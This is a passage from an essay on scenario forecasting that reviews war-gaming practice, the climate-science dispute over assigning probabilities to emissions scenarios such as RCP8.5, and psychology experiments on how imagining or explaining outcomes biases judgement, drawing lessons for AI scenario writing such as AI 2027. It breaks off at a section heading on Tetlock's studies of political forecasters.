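These lessons resemble what happened in the AI Futures Project's games, but the similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. Intelligence Rising was designed to explore races, and the AI Futures Project's games start in the middle of one, just after a theft, so we would expect their players to worry about races and cybersecurity. The facilitators also drew their lessons largely from their own experience of running the games. The way agreements broke down in the games is more informative, because it resulted from the players' own choices.

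### Who plays and who pays

In the 1950s, two divisions of RAND ran games about the Cold War. The mathematicians in one were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists in the other held back, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). Anyone who saw only one division's games would have had a badly incomplete idea of how a crisis might go.

The officials in the games of the early 1960s were cautious too. The participant who spoke to WGBH hoped this meant that real escalation was difficult to start, but he also noticed that the Americans expected the Soviets to behave much as they did themselves. Because Americans also played the Soviet side, the games could show how American officials thought a crisis would go, and perhaps how they would act in one, but they were poor evidence of how Soviet leaders would act. AI exercises have the same problem when researchers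 from San Francisco play the Chinese leadership.

Designers can also make an enemy too strong. Cancian and colleagues write that before the 1991 Gulf War, American planners took Iraq's forces at face value, and their models predicted American casualties several orders of magnitude too high. Overestimating an enemy may be a reasonable way to prepare an army, but it makes for bad forecasts. Similarly, the classified games in which the United States reportedly does badly over Taiwan may have been meant to find weaknesses, or may have covered only the first few days of the war.

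Organisers sometimes overrule the players. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a huge American military exercise, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, because they had other things to test and troops waiting to take part. After that, little could be learned from the final American victory, and the success of the surprise attack was probably the exercise's most valuable result.

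Publishing the rules and every move would make this kind of steering easier to spot. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies war games, told the Hoover Institution that she had to publish the design and data of her own games so that others could repeat them. She said the US Department of Defense generally doesn't do this.

Games are also good at persuading people. At the launch of the Taiwan report, Becca Wasser of the Center for a New American Security called war games one of the easiest ways to get decision makers "onboard" (Naval News, *CSIS Wargame*). In July 2026, CSIS had members of Congress respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Legislators probably remember a problem better after having to choose a response to it than after reading a briefing.

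But players will remember an unrepresentative game just as well. A legislator who played the run in which China lost its fleet in one turn would form a vivid but mistaken belief. CSIS could correct for that run because it had 23 others, whereas most people play a tabletop exercise only once.

### Does role-play predict better than thinking?

In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), the forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested the accuracy of role-play on six real conflicts whose outcomes the participants were unlikely to know. In one, artists had occupied a museum to demand financial support from their government. Some participants read a description and predicted the outcome. Others acted out the conflict as the people involved, and Green counted whatever they decided as a forecast. Unaided judgement was right 28% of the time, game theorists 37%, and role-play 64%.

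A writer who imagines each side's point of view alone may not get the same benefit. Green and Scott Armstrong's *Role Thinking* (2011) tested this with nine conflicts, asking people to think carefully about how each party would see the situation before predicting its decision. Students were right 33% of the time and more experienced participants 31%, hardly better than the 28% expected from guessing. When groups of students played the parties and dealt with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

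Scenario writers spend much of their time asking what a government or a company would do next. Green and Armstrong's results suggest that having people argue out the answer improves accuracy a lot, while asking the question alone adds very little.

Readers have good reasons not to rely on the exact figures. Nine conflicts is a small sample, and Green chose them. The participants picked from a short list of possible outcomes, whereas someone forecasting AI has to work out what the possibilities are. Role-players may also have done better partly because they worked in groups and spent longer on each conflict. Negotiations over superintelligence also have no precedent, unlike pay disputes and protests, which have many.

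A scenario writer could use a war game to test a single doubtful step. For example, twenty groups could each play the committee that votes on a slowdown in *AI 2027*, starting from the same facts. If 15 of them voted to carry on, that would be a rough reason to treat the race ending as more likely, and recordings of the other five would show what had persuaded them to slow down.

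## Climate scenarios and the dispute over probabilities

Shell's planners wrote scenarios for the company's managers and usually left out probabilities. Climate scientists publish theirs for any government, insurer or journalist to use, and since 2001 they have argued publicly about whether to say how likely each scenario is.

How much the planet warms this century depends partly on how much carbon dioxide (CO₂) people emit. Emissions depend on how many people there are, how rich they become and where they get their energy. Nobody can predict these things as far as 2100, so researchers write several storylines and work out how the climate would change in each.

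### From a storyline to a temperature

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC, which reviews climate research for governments, published a set of scenarios known as SRES, after the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. It had four storylines:

| Storyline | World population | Economy and technology |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Peaks mid-century, then falls | Very fast growth, and poorer regions catch up |
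| A2 | Keeps growing | Regions go their own way, with slower technological change |
| B1 | Same as A1 | Shift to services and clean technology, with global cooperation |
| B2 | Grows more slowly than in A2 | Moderate growth and local solutions |

A1 had three versions: one that relied on fossil fuels (A1FI), one that moved away from them (A1T) and one that balanced the two (A1B). None of the storylines included new climate policies.

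To turn a storyline into emissions, researchers can start from an equation that Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, credits to Yoichi Kaya:

CO₂ emissions = population × (GDP/population) × (energy/GDP) × (carbon/energy).

Two worlds with the same population and wealth can have very different emissions, as A1FI and A1T do. Suppose that by 2100 the population is 1.25 times as large, people are three times as rich, and each dollar of GDP takes half as much energy. If each unit of energy releases 20% less carbon, emissions change by a factor of 1.25 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.5. If it releases 80% less, the factor is 1.25 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.38.

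The four factors affect one another, since a richer country can spend more on efficient technology. Researchers therefore fed the storylines into six computer models, which produced 40 scenarios. The IPCC's *Working Group III* concluded that a single storyline could lead to many different emissions paths. Scenarios with different driving forces could also end up with similar emissions.

Another model then converts emissions into concentrations of gases in the air, and a climate model converts those into warming. In Schneider's account, CO₂ triples by 2100 in A1FI and doubles in A1T, and the full set of scenarios and models gives warming of about 1.5 to 6°C above 1990 levels.

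The next set, the four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), started in the middle of this chain by specifying how concentrations change, so climate modellers could begin work without waiting for a finished story about society. The number in each RCP's name is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Researchers reintroduced stories with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) describes as five trajectories for how societies may develop. Researchers combine each story with a level of heating, so SSP5-8.5 is the fifth story with 8.5 watts per square metre.

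### "Equally sound"

SRES called its six main scenarios "equally sound" and deliberately did not rank them by likelihood. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, had urged that it include probabilities. In May 2001 he wrote in *Nature* that without probabilities policy analysts "would be left to work out the implicit probability assignments for themselves". Morgan reproduces the passage in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*.

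In July 2001, climate researchers who wanted a probability range for future warming assumed that 35 of the SRES scenarios were equally likely. Equal weighting still involves a choice, because the result depends on what is weighted. Equal weights on the six main scenarios give the A1 storyline a 50% chance, because three of the six belong to it, while equal weights on the four storylines give it 25%.

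Schneider reasoned that risk is probability multiplied by consequence, so a politician choosing between spending on climate, housing and clean water needs to know both. He asked colleagues who thought the future unknowable why they weren't all working to stop the next 10-kilometre asteroid. An impact would be appalling, but everyone knows the odds are about one in 100 million per year. He put the chance of "nasty" climate events at one in two or more. He thought that if experts refused to give odds because the numbers would be subjective and divisive, politicians would have to guess what the experts believed.

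He also thought it ridiculous to consider the egalitarian B1 as likely as a world of greed, and he asked audiences at his talks to vote. He described the choice as one between "egalitarian sharing" and "business as usual/personal gain", so he was calling A1FI, the most fossil-fuelled scenario in the set, "business as usual" well before the dispute over RCP8.5. Out of thousands of people, no more than half a dozen ranked B1 above A1FI. A show of hands at a lecture by someone with a known opinion is poor evidence, and it only ranks two scenarios, both of which could be very unlikely.

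### Can anyone give odds on human choices?

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who helped write the SRES, replied in *Nature* that July. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they argued that researchers should study every possible outcome instead of guessing at the most probable one. They thought probabilities for human choices would be spurious. Researchers can't repeat the twenty-first century and count the results, as a physicist can with an experiment. People also react to forecasts. If experts announce a 70% chance of very high emissions, governments may cut emissions in response. Van Vuuren and Riahi, who also build scenarios, call this "reflexive uncertainty".

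Lempert, Nakićenović and colleagues (2004) made the argument more fully three years later in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They define deep uncertainty as a situation in which decision makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the inputs are, or how to value the outcomes. They argue that collecting experts' probabilities in that situation may do harm for two reasons. The probabilities may be inaccurate and lead decision makers to concentrate resources on too few dangers. Decision makers will also tend to believe the experts whose probabilities suit the policies they already favour.

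Lempert and colleagues do accept probabilities for some physical quantities, such as climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO₂. Researchers can estimate it by comparing models with past temperatures. One such estimate, which Schneider also cites, gives a 50% chance of 2°C or less and a 10% chance of 6.8°C or more. Lempert and colleagues find this kind of method much less convincing for economies and technologies, because the twenty-first century may differ from the twentieth as much as the twentieth did from the nineteenth.

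Lempert and colleagues instead start from a policy and look for the futures in which it fails. Given thousands of computer-generated futures, an analyst who wants probabilities would weight them and report the likely range of warming in 2100. Lempert and colleagues would sort them by whether the policy works, find out what the failures have in common, and look for a cheap way to guard against them. They would then report how likely severe damage would have to be before a different policy became the better choice.

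This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can plan without a full set of probabilities, but it only partly answers Schneider, because somebody still has to judge whether the probability of severe damage is above or below that threshold. Lempert and colleagues admit that their method is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, since analysts have to choose openly which futures to leave themselves exposed to. They also say that ordinary probabilities are probably more useful when scientists can set firm limits on a problem, or when there are few ways to hedge.

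The IPCC (2007) set out both positions and called the weighting of different futures "a matter of considerable debate". Some of its scientists were wary of experts' probabilities even in physics. Morgan recalls that the IPCC's physical science group did not use the results of his team's survey of experts on how airborne particles affect warming, because "expert elicitation is not science".

### How a story hides the other routes

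Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and David Keith, a climate researcher, objected in 2008 to the storylines themselves. They thought detailed storylines more often narrowed planners' idea of what could happen, although people usually defend scenarios as a way to widen it. Each added detail makes a story feel more probable and makes it harder to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome, even when those are just as likely.

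A planner who reads a vivid account of a world with high emissions because poor countries industrialise with coal may come to think of high emissions and a coal boom as the same thing. If coal then declines, high emissions will seem ruled out, although cheap gas, a larger population or slow progress in efficiency could still cause them. The SRES modellers had found that different causes could produce similar emissions, but a reader who sees one story per outcome won't learn that from the stories.

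Morgan's evidence that people are overconfident is strong. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a background note for a workshop at which Morgan's centre discussed alternatives, summarises 21 studies with over 10,000 questions. Researchers asked people for ranges so wide that the true value should have fallen outside only 2% of the time, but it fell outside between 5% and 50% of the time. The note also plots forecasts of American energy use in 2000, all made between 1960 and 1980, and even those with fairly wide ranges missed the true figure.

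But this shows that people are overconfident in general, and is only weak evidence on whether storylines make them more so. Schoemaker's students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which is the opposite of what Morgan and Keith would predict. The workshop note includes a question for participants about whether the concerns about scenarios are "overblown". Psychologists have tested the effect of detail more directly in the laboratory.

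The note also corrects a confusion on both sides of the probability dispute. A scenario is a single path through the possible values of population, income, emissions and other variables, and the probability that the future follows any exact path is zero. Schneider conceded this. According to the note, this is the only strictly correct argument against giving scenarios probabilities, but there was no known case of the SRES team using it. The argument does not rule out probabilities for ranges of values. An expert can estimate the chance that emissions in 2050 will be between 40 and 60 billion tonnes, but cannot sensibly estimate the chance that they will be exactly 50 billion.

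Morgan and Keith therefore proposed scenarios that each cover a range of possible outcomes, and a method called bounding analysis. To project electricity demand, for example, an analyst would list every development that could make it very high and, separately, every one that could make it very low, then have critics challenge and extend both lists several times. The analyst ends up with many routes to each outcome and does not favour any one of them.

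In *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, Morgan also suggests working backwards from the decision. Suppose a forecaster can predict the price of a fuel only to within 50%, giving a range of $50 to $150. If the competing technology becomes worthwhile only at $200, the forecast is already good enough, and a more detailed scenario would be wasted effort. Where no useful prediction is possible, he recommends looking for a decision that works across the range of possible outcomes or that people can make in stages. On this point he agrees with Lempert and colleagues.

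A bounding analysis has a drawback that Morgan doesn't mention. Its two lists contain no sequence of events, so nobody has to check whether the items could happen together or in what order. Kokotajlo's team found its missing verification programme through that kind of check.

### RCP8.5 becomes "business as usual"

Researchers developed RCP8.5, the highest of the four concentration pathways, as a high-emissions scenario. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium notes that scientific and popular writers nevertheless widely described it as "business as usual", meaning what will happen if the world carries on as it is.

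Readers could easily mistake RCP8.5, an extreme case, for the expected future without climate policy, because it was the only one of the four pathways whose underlying story had no such policy. But a world without climate policy could develop in many ways. The six main SRES scenarios all left out climate policy, and they ranged from clean, high-technology worlds to the fossil-fuel-intensive A1FI.

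In *Emissions*, a January 2020 commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters told researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy. The worst case, RCP8.5, assumed an enormous expansion of coal burning, while wind and solar power were becoming cheap. Hausfather and Peters thought current trends pointed to about 3°C of warming.

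The climate scientist Michael Mann (2020) objected the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. He pointed out that people usually cited a range of 3–5°C, and that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. The second point is a fair warning about how people use such arguments, but it doesn't affect whether RCP8.5 is likely. Mann's colleague Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought doing so was "just not very substantive".

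The strongest factual defence of RCP8.5 came that August. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions (2020)* reports that total emissions so far were within 1% of those in the scenario, that RCP8.5 is the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and that its emissions in 2100 are still "highly plausible".

The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because running totals can match even when the trends differ. Suppose a scenario has emissions of 30, 32, 34, 36 and 38 units over five periods, while real emissions are 33, 34, 34, 34 and 34. The totals are 170 and 169, which differ by less than 1%, but the scenario's emissions are still rising at the end and real emissions have stopped growing. The four pathways had also barely separated by 2020, so a close match up to then could not show which of them the world would follow to 2100. The claim about mid-century is more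 relevant, but it depends on a forecast of how people will use energy and land, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Others defended using RCP8.5, though not as a forecast. The DMDU Society's *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), a reply to Hausfather and Peters from specialists in decisions under deep uncertainty, warns that a single set of best-guess probabilities can give decision makers false certainty and lead to costly adjustments later. It recommends plans with warning signals and trigger points. For example, a city could build a sea wall on foundations strong enough for a taller one, then add height if the sea rises faster than an agreed rate. Its planners would want to know how that plan fares under RCP8.5 even if such high emissions had only a 5% chance.

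Severe warming can be more likely than the emissions path in RCP8.5. If the climate turns out to be very sensitive to CO₂, moderate emissions could cause as much warming as RCP8.5 does in an average model. An engineer who threw out every study based on RCP8.5 would lose useful information about a hotter world.

The scenario builders have since moved towards Hausfather and Peters's position. The SSPs kept the 8.5-watt level, but in 2021 the IPCC's sixth assessment described the likelihood of such high emissions as low. The highest scenario in the set designed for the next round of climate models has lower emissions, because its designers now consider the old level implausible given cheap renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the design, had earlier co-written *Avoiding hazards of best-guess climate scenarios* (Grubler, O'Neill and van Vuuren, 2006).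 Calling a scenario implausible is a judgement about probability, though a much more modest one than giving odds on every path.

Users still make up their own probabilities, as Schneider predicted. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Recalibrating climate risks* explains that investors can't price assets without them. It describes a study that started with 5,905 published estimates of the social cost of carbon (the harm done by each extra tonne of CO₂) and used them to work out how likely different futures are. This is more careful than treating every scenario as equally likely, but how often economists publish a number is a questionable guide to how likely it is to be right.

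People who write scenarios about AI face the same problem. Readers treated RCP8.5 as the expected future even though its description called it "high", and they treated 2027 as the median forecast of *AI 2027*'s authors despite its caveats. A writer can make such misreadings less likely by stating the scenario's purpose and likelihood in the same sentence as its name: "This is a stress test for coastal defences, and we think there is a 2–10% chance that emissions will be at least this high." The probability isn't zero because it covers all emissions at or above the scenario's level, and giving it as a range avoids claiming more precision than the writer has.

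## Laboratory experiments on imagining and explaining outcomes

Morgan and Keith complained in 2008 that each added detail makes a climate storyline feel more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, had already tested this idea on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. By the conjunction rule, the invasion and suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the forecasters who read about Poland gave an average estimate more than three times as high.

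| Event in 1983 | Cause added | Average estimate without the cause | Average estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The flood question went to students, and the forecasters answered the other two.

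*Conjunction Fallacy*, a forum post about the experiment, asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. But the result counts less against scenarios than it seems to. No forecaster broke the rule, because nobody saw both versions. The people who read about Poland may have learned of an obvious way for relations to collapse. If their estimate of 0.47% was right, the others should have said at least 0.47%, and a scenario would have helped them imagine how a break could happen. If 0.14% was right for the break alone, the story about Poland inflated the estimate. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. The fact that relations survived 1983 doesn't show it either, because that was almost certain on both estimates.

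Adding a cause makes an event seem more probable mainly when the cause seems connected to the event. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F, chosen at random from a health survey of men in British Columbia. Of these students, 58% mistakenly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question paired Mr F's heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, only 29% of a new group made the same mistake.

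Motives have the same effect. Students read about a businessman with a conviction for smuggling and ranked what the police might discover about him. When the list included killing an employee, 23% ranked this above drug addiction, compared with 50% when the list gave the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police". Tversky and Kahneman found that a cause or motive tends to raise estimates when it is plausible but does not immediately come to mind. Scenario writers hope to discover causes of this kind, so a discovery that gives them a good new idea can easily also inflate their probability estimates.

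Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people first answer an easier question, which is how likely a break in relations would be if the Soviet Union invaded. Someone might answer 40%. If the invasion has a 1% chance, the chance of both events is only 0.4%, but the person starts from 40% and doesn't lower it enough.

They approved of scenarios for stimulating the imagination, showing that something is feasible and setting bounds on probabilities. They thought scenarios could be highly misleading as the main way of estimating probabilities, and not only because of the conjunction rule. A plan with 14 steps, each 95% likely to work if the earlier ones have, has a 49% chance of success (0.95¹⁴), so failure is slightly more likely. But a writer can describe success in one coherent story, whereas the plan can fail in 14 different ways, none with more than a 5% chance. A policy scenario such as *AI 2040*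 has to describe success, so its writers need some other way to add up the chances of failure.

Changing how a question is asked can reduce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher number for the second question. That share fell to 31% when students also had to estimate how many men were over 55. It fell to 25% when the questions asked for a number of men out of 100, and to 11% with both changes. A scenario writer could ask how many of 100 possible futures contain an invasion, how many contain a break in relations, and how many contain both. This would help make the estimates consistent, though they may all still be wrong.

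### Picturing one outcome

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Other psychologists had thought that explaining an event leads people to expect it because they have found causes for it. Carroll suspected that making the event easier to imagine was enough.

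People who use the simulation heuristic judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can construct a story that leads to it. This is often sensible, because likely outcomes tend to be easier to imagine. It misleads people when an outcome is easy to imagine for another reason, for instance because an experimenter told them to imagine it or because they spent a year writing about it. In the related availability heuristic, people judge by how easily they remember examples. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) analysed the large literature on ease of recall and found that the feeling of ease explains only part of how ease of recall affects judgement.

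Explaining a single outcome also makes it seem more likely to people. In a 1977 experiment, Ross and colleagues gave participants the case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain something a patient might later have done, such as committing suicide. The participants knew that the event was hypothetical, but afterwards they thought it more likely. In another experiment, people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it.

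Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed such experiments and argued that they all have people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true. People then ask how well it fits the evidence, usually find that it fits quite well, and give the alternatives less attention. On this account, the danger comes from the temporary assumption, so people can be affected without writing anything elaborate.

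Kokotajlo's habit of writing forwards therefore protects him only partly. He doesn't begin with an ending, so he has no particular conclusion to explain. But he treats each year's history as true while he writes the next, so by the last chapter he has spent weeks assuming that a long list of guesses is true.

The simulation heuristic can also make an outcome seem less likely. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Sanna and colleagues about a war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who had to list two thoughts about an alternative outcome came to think it more likely, while those who had to list ten came to think it less likely, apparently because they struggled to find that many. The *AI 2027* team struggled to write a realistic long slowdown, and this difficulty may likewise have lowered its estimate of how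 likely one is, whether or not a long slowdown is in fact unlikely.

### Explaining a second outcome

The simplest remedy is to explain another outcome as well. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested this on 115 people who considered themselves knowledgeable about baseball. Early in the 1993 season, participants read about the seven teams in one division. Most then had to explain why the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some of these also had to explain a victory by another team. All participants estimated the chance that the Expos would finish first.

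| Victories explained | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Expos | 68.6% |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45.3% |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51.4% |
| Expos, then another team of the participant's choice | 45.1% |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64.5% |

Explaining for a few minutes why the Expos might win raised the estimated probability of their victory by 23 percentage points. Also explaining why another plausible team might win removed most or all of that increase. Explaining a victory by the Florida Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to win, made almost no difference to it.

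The second explanation seems to have made people consider more possible outcomes. Participants who explained a victory by the Cardinals did not rank the Cardinals much higher than the control group did. They ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher instead, although nobody had asked them to explain a Phillies victory. The Phillies were leading the division and went on to win it. One baseball season can't show that the method improves accuracy, and even the control group was probably too confident about the Expos. On average, that group ranked the Phillies slightly above the Expos, so if it gave both teams a similar chance of winning, only about 8% remained for the other five teams.

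Hirt and Markman found the same pattern in a study about firefighters. They gave 307 students data in which risk-taking was unrelated to success in the job. Students who explained why risk-takers make better firefighters then estimated a correlation of 0.65. Those who explained why they make worse ones estimated −0.17, and a control group that explained nothing estimated 0.32. Students who explained two of the possible relationships, in any combination, gave estimates close to the control group's. They were no less confident in their answers, and their written reasons often mentioned the possibility they hadn't been asked to explain.

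In a football experiment with 548 students, explaining both a narrow win and a convincing win by the same team also removed the bias, even though the facts these students remembered still favoured that team more than the facts the control group remembered. If this holds for scenarios, a second story might help even when it resembles the first, and writing a second ending for *AI 2027* may have improved its writers' judgement more than critics of the single path assume. That inference is shaky because the second explanation in the experiment still implied a different answer to the question students had to judge, whereas both endings of *AI 2027* have AGI arriving at the same time.

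The choice of the second outcome matters more. Someone who writes a scenario about slow AI progress while finding it absurd is like a baseball fan explaining an implausible victory by the Marlins. The exercise may leave their confidence unchanged or even increase it. It would be better to use an alternative scenario written by someone who believes in it, or at least one that the writer finds plausible. Sieck (2006) found a related remedy. In two experiments, people were less overconfident when they evaluated each option independently.

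Not every experiment finds that explanations cause bias. Munnich and colleagues showed 112 online workers and 166 psychology students descriptions of four studies. Some participants also saw the results, and others saw the results with an explanation. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that explanations would lead participants to rate the results as less surprising and more likely to replicate, but they found little sign of either effect. Just before giving these ratings, all participants had explained how each study could have turned out differently, and the researchers suspect that this removed the bias. That would fit Hirt and Markman's results, but it is a guess made after the fact, and testing it would require a group that skipped the alternative explanations.

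### How does a zip work?

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

This doesn't contradict the baseball experiment, in which writing an explanation made people more confident. The baseball fans estimated the probability of an event, while Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their own knowledge. The tasks also differed. A fan can explain an Expos victory by mentioning good pitching, without noticing what the explanation leaves out. Someone explaining a zip has to say what the slider does to the teeth, and notices the gap in their knowledge when they reach a step they can't describe.

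Scenario writers both tell a story and explain how its events happen. A writer can include the plot point "China merges its AI projects" without knowing how the merger would happen. Working out who gives the order, which companies resist and where the chips go is much more like explaining how a zip works. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of devices far more than their knowledge of stories such as film plots. Telling a story may therefore expose few gaps in the writer's understanding unless the writer also explains how one event produces the next.

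Experts probably benefit too. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and notes recent views that scientists' explanations may not be so different. The *AI 2040* team seems to have experienced the same effect when it discovered that its pause depended on missing verification technology.

However, a writer can respond to a gap in ways that make the story less probable. In *Temporal explanations*, Kelly and Khemlani (2023) studied how people make sense of conflicting timelines. Participants preferred explanations that reconciled the conflict to rejecting one of the claims, and this led them to make a new kind of conjunction error. The *AI 2040* team resolved its conflict by adding a crash programme to develop the technology. This was useful policy advice, but it also meant that one more thing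 had to go right for the plan to work.

Noticing a gap in their understanding may not change people's opinions either. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who tried to explain how a policy works became less sure that they understood it and more moderate in their views on it. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the work in 2021, people again became less sure of their understanding, but not more moderate. A scenario writer could likewise discover that they don't know how a treaty would work and remain just as confident that governments will sign one.

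### Assuming the plan has failed

The premortem is the best-known practical use of this research. A leader tells a team to assume that its plan has failed spectacularly. The members each write down every reason they can think of for the failure, then take turns reading them out, and the leader uses the list to improve the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007, when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

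Klein was citing a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which found something more modest. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the often-repeated figure doesn't show that people were correct more often. If a team lists ten reasons without the exercise and 13 with it, the three extra ones could all be worthless.

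Later experiments provide better evidence. Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose work Collins summarises, randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to small teams. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, either by brainstorming or by holding a premortem. A panel that did not know which method each team had used scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and were better at finding the unexpected problems that had arisen in the real project behind the exercise.

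This study is close to the test needed for claims that writing scenarios raises new considerations, because it had a comparison group, gave the groups equal time and used outside judges. It shows that experienced people can find important problems in less than an hour by imagining a particular future, though it does not show that writing a long scenario would work equally well.

A premortem also makes people less confident. Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its disadvantages or its pros and cons. When the students then thought of solutions, the premortem group's confidence rose the most. Koehler's account predicts the drop, because the students were explaining a single outcome, failure, that they had assumed to be true. The premortem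 may work by countering one bias with another, which improves the judgement of a team that was too optimistic but could make a realistic team too pessimistic.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined doing badly became less overconfident, especially compared with those who imagined doing well. But they blamed their imagined failures more on luck, the weather and other things outside their control, and they were no more likely to take action to improve their results. Writers of a policy scenario could make the same mistake by blaming every failure on a foreign government rather than on their own plan.

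Teams don't always act on the risks they identify in a premortem. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams making video games over a year. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons why its project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complicated, but surprisingly few teams simplified their designs. EFCOG, a group of contractors in the US nuclear industry, reported better results. It reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and concluded that they had greatly helped project teams identify risks. The review covered real projects but, unlike the torpedo experiment, did not use random assignment.

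### An hour in the laboratory and a year at a desk

Whether imagining the future helps or harms judgement seems to depend on three features of the task. The first is the number of outcomes, since people who explain only one become too confident in it, but those who explain several plausible ones mostly don't. The second is whether people spell out a mechanism, which makes them notice what they don't understand, or only picture the result, which gives them no reason to. The third is whether they start from an outcome or work forwards to one, but the evidence on this is much weaker. Researchers supplied the outcome in nearly all these experiments, so the experiments tested something closer to the stories that Kokotajlo criticises than to his own method.

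A year of work on a scenario could strengthen the bias, since the writer returns to the same future hundreds of times. It could also weaken it, because the writer has time to find obstacles that a student with a few minutes would miss. We can't tell from the experiments which effect is larger.

Expertise offers only a little protection. Hirt and Markman found that the explanation task affected knowledgeable participants less than others in both the baseball and football experiments, but the average baseball fan's estimate still moved by 23 points. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, training in statistics helped people when they could compare an event directly with a more detailed version of it. It did not help in the same way when they saw only one version, as people writing scenarios usually do.

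Having to defend a judgement may help more. Hirt and Markman cite an experiment in which people assessed evidence without the usual bias when they expected to justify their conclusions to others and have them compared with experts' conclusions. Telling people to be unbiased had failed in an earlier study. *AI 2027* had more than 100 reviewers, so its writers knew they would have to defend it. Kokotajlo's median moved later while he was working on a story set in 2027, which is the opposite of what the explanation experiments would lead one to expect. Nobody knows, though, how far it would have moved if he had been writing something else.

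Researchers could test the missing condition by giving forecasters the same facts about AI in 2026. Some would explain how a given outcome came about by 2030, while others would write forwards one year at a time with no ending supplied. Half of each group would write one story and half would write two. If writing forwards protects people from being swayed by their own story, forecasters who wrote a single story forwards should move less towards their ending than those who explained a given outcome move towards that outcome. Measuring accuracy would still require questions with known answers, which Tetlock had in his scenario exercises with political experts.

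## Two studies of political forecasters who worked with scenarios

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked political experts to consider many detailed futures for Canada and for the Japanese economy, and found that this made their probabilities worse. In 2011 he and his colleagues began a randomised trial in which some volunteers learned to use scenarios before forecasting world events, and those volunteers' probabilities got better.

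### How Canada's futures came to 158%

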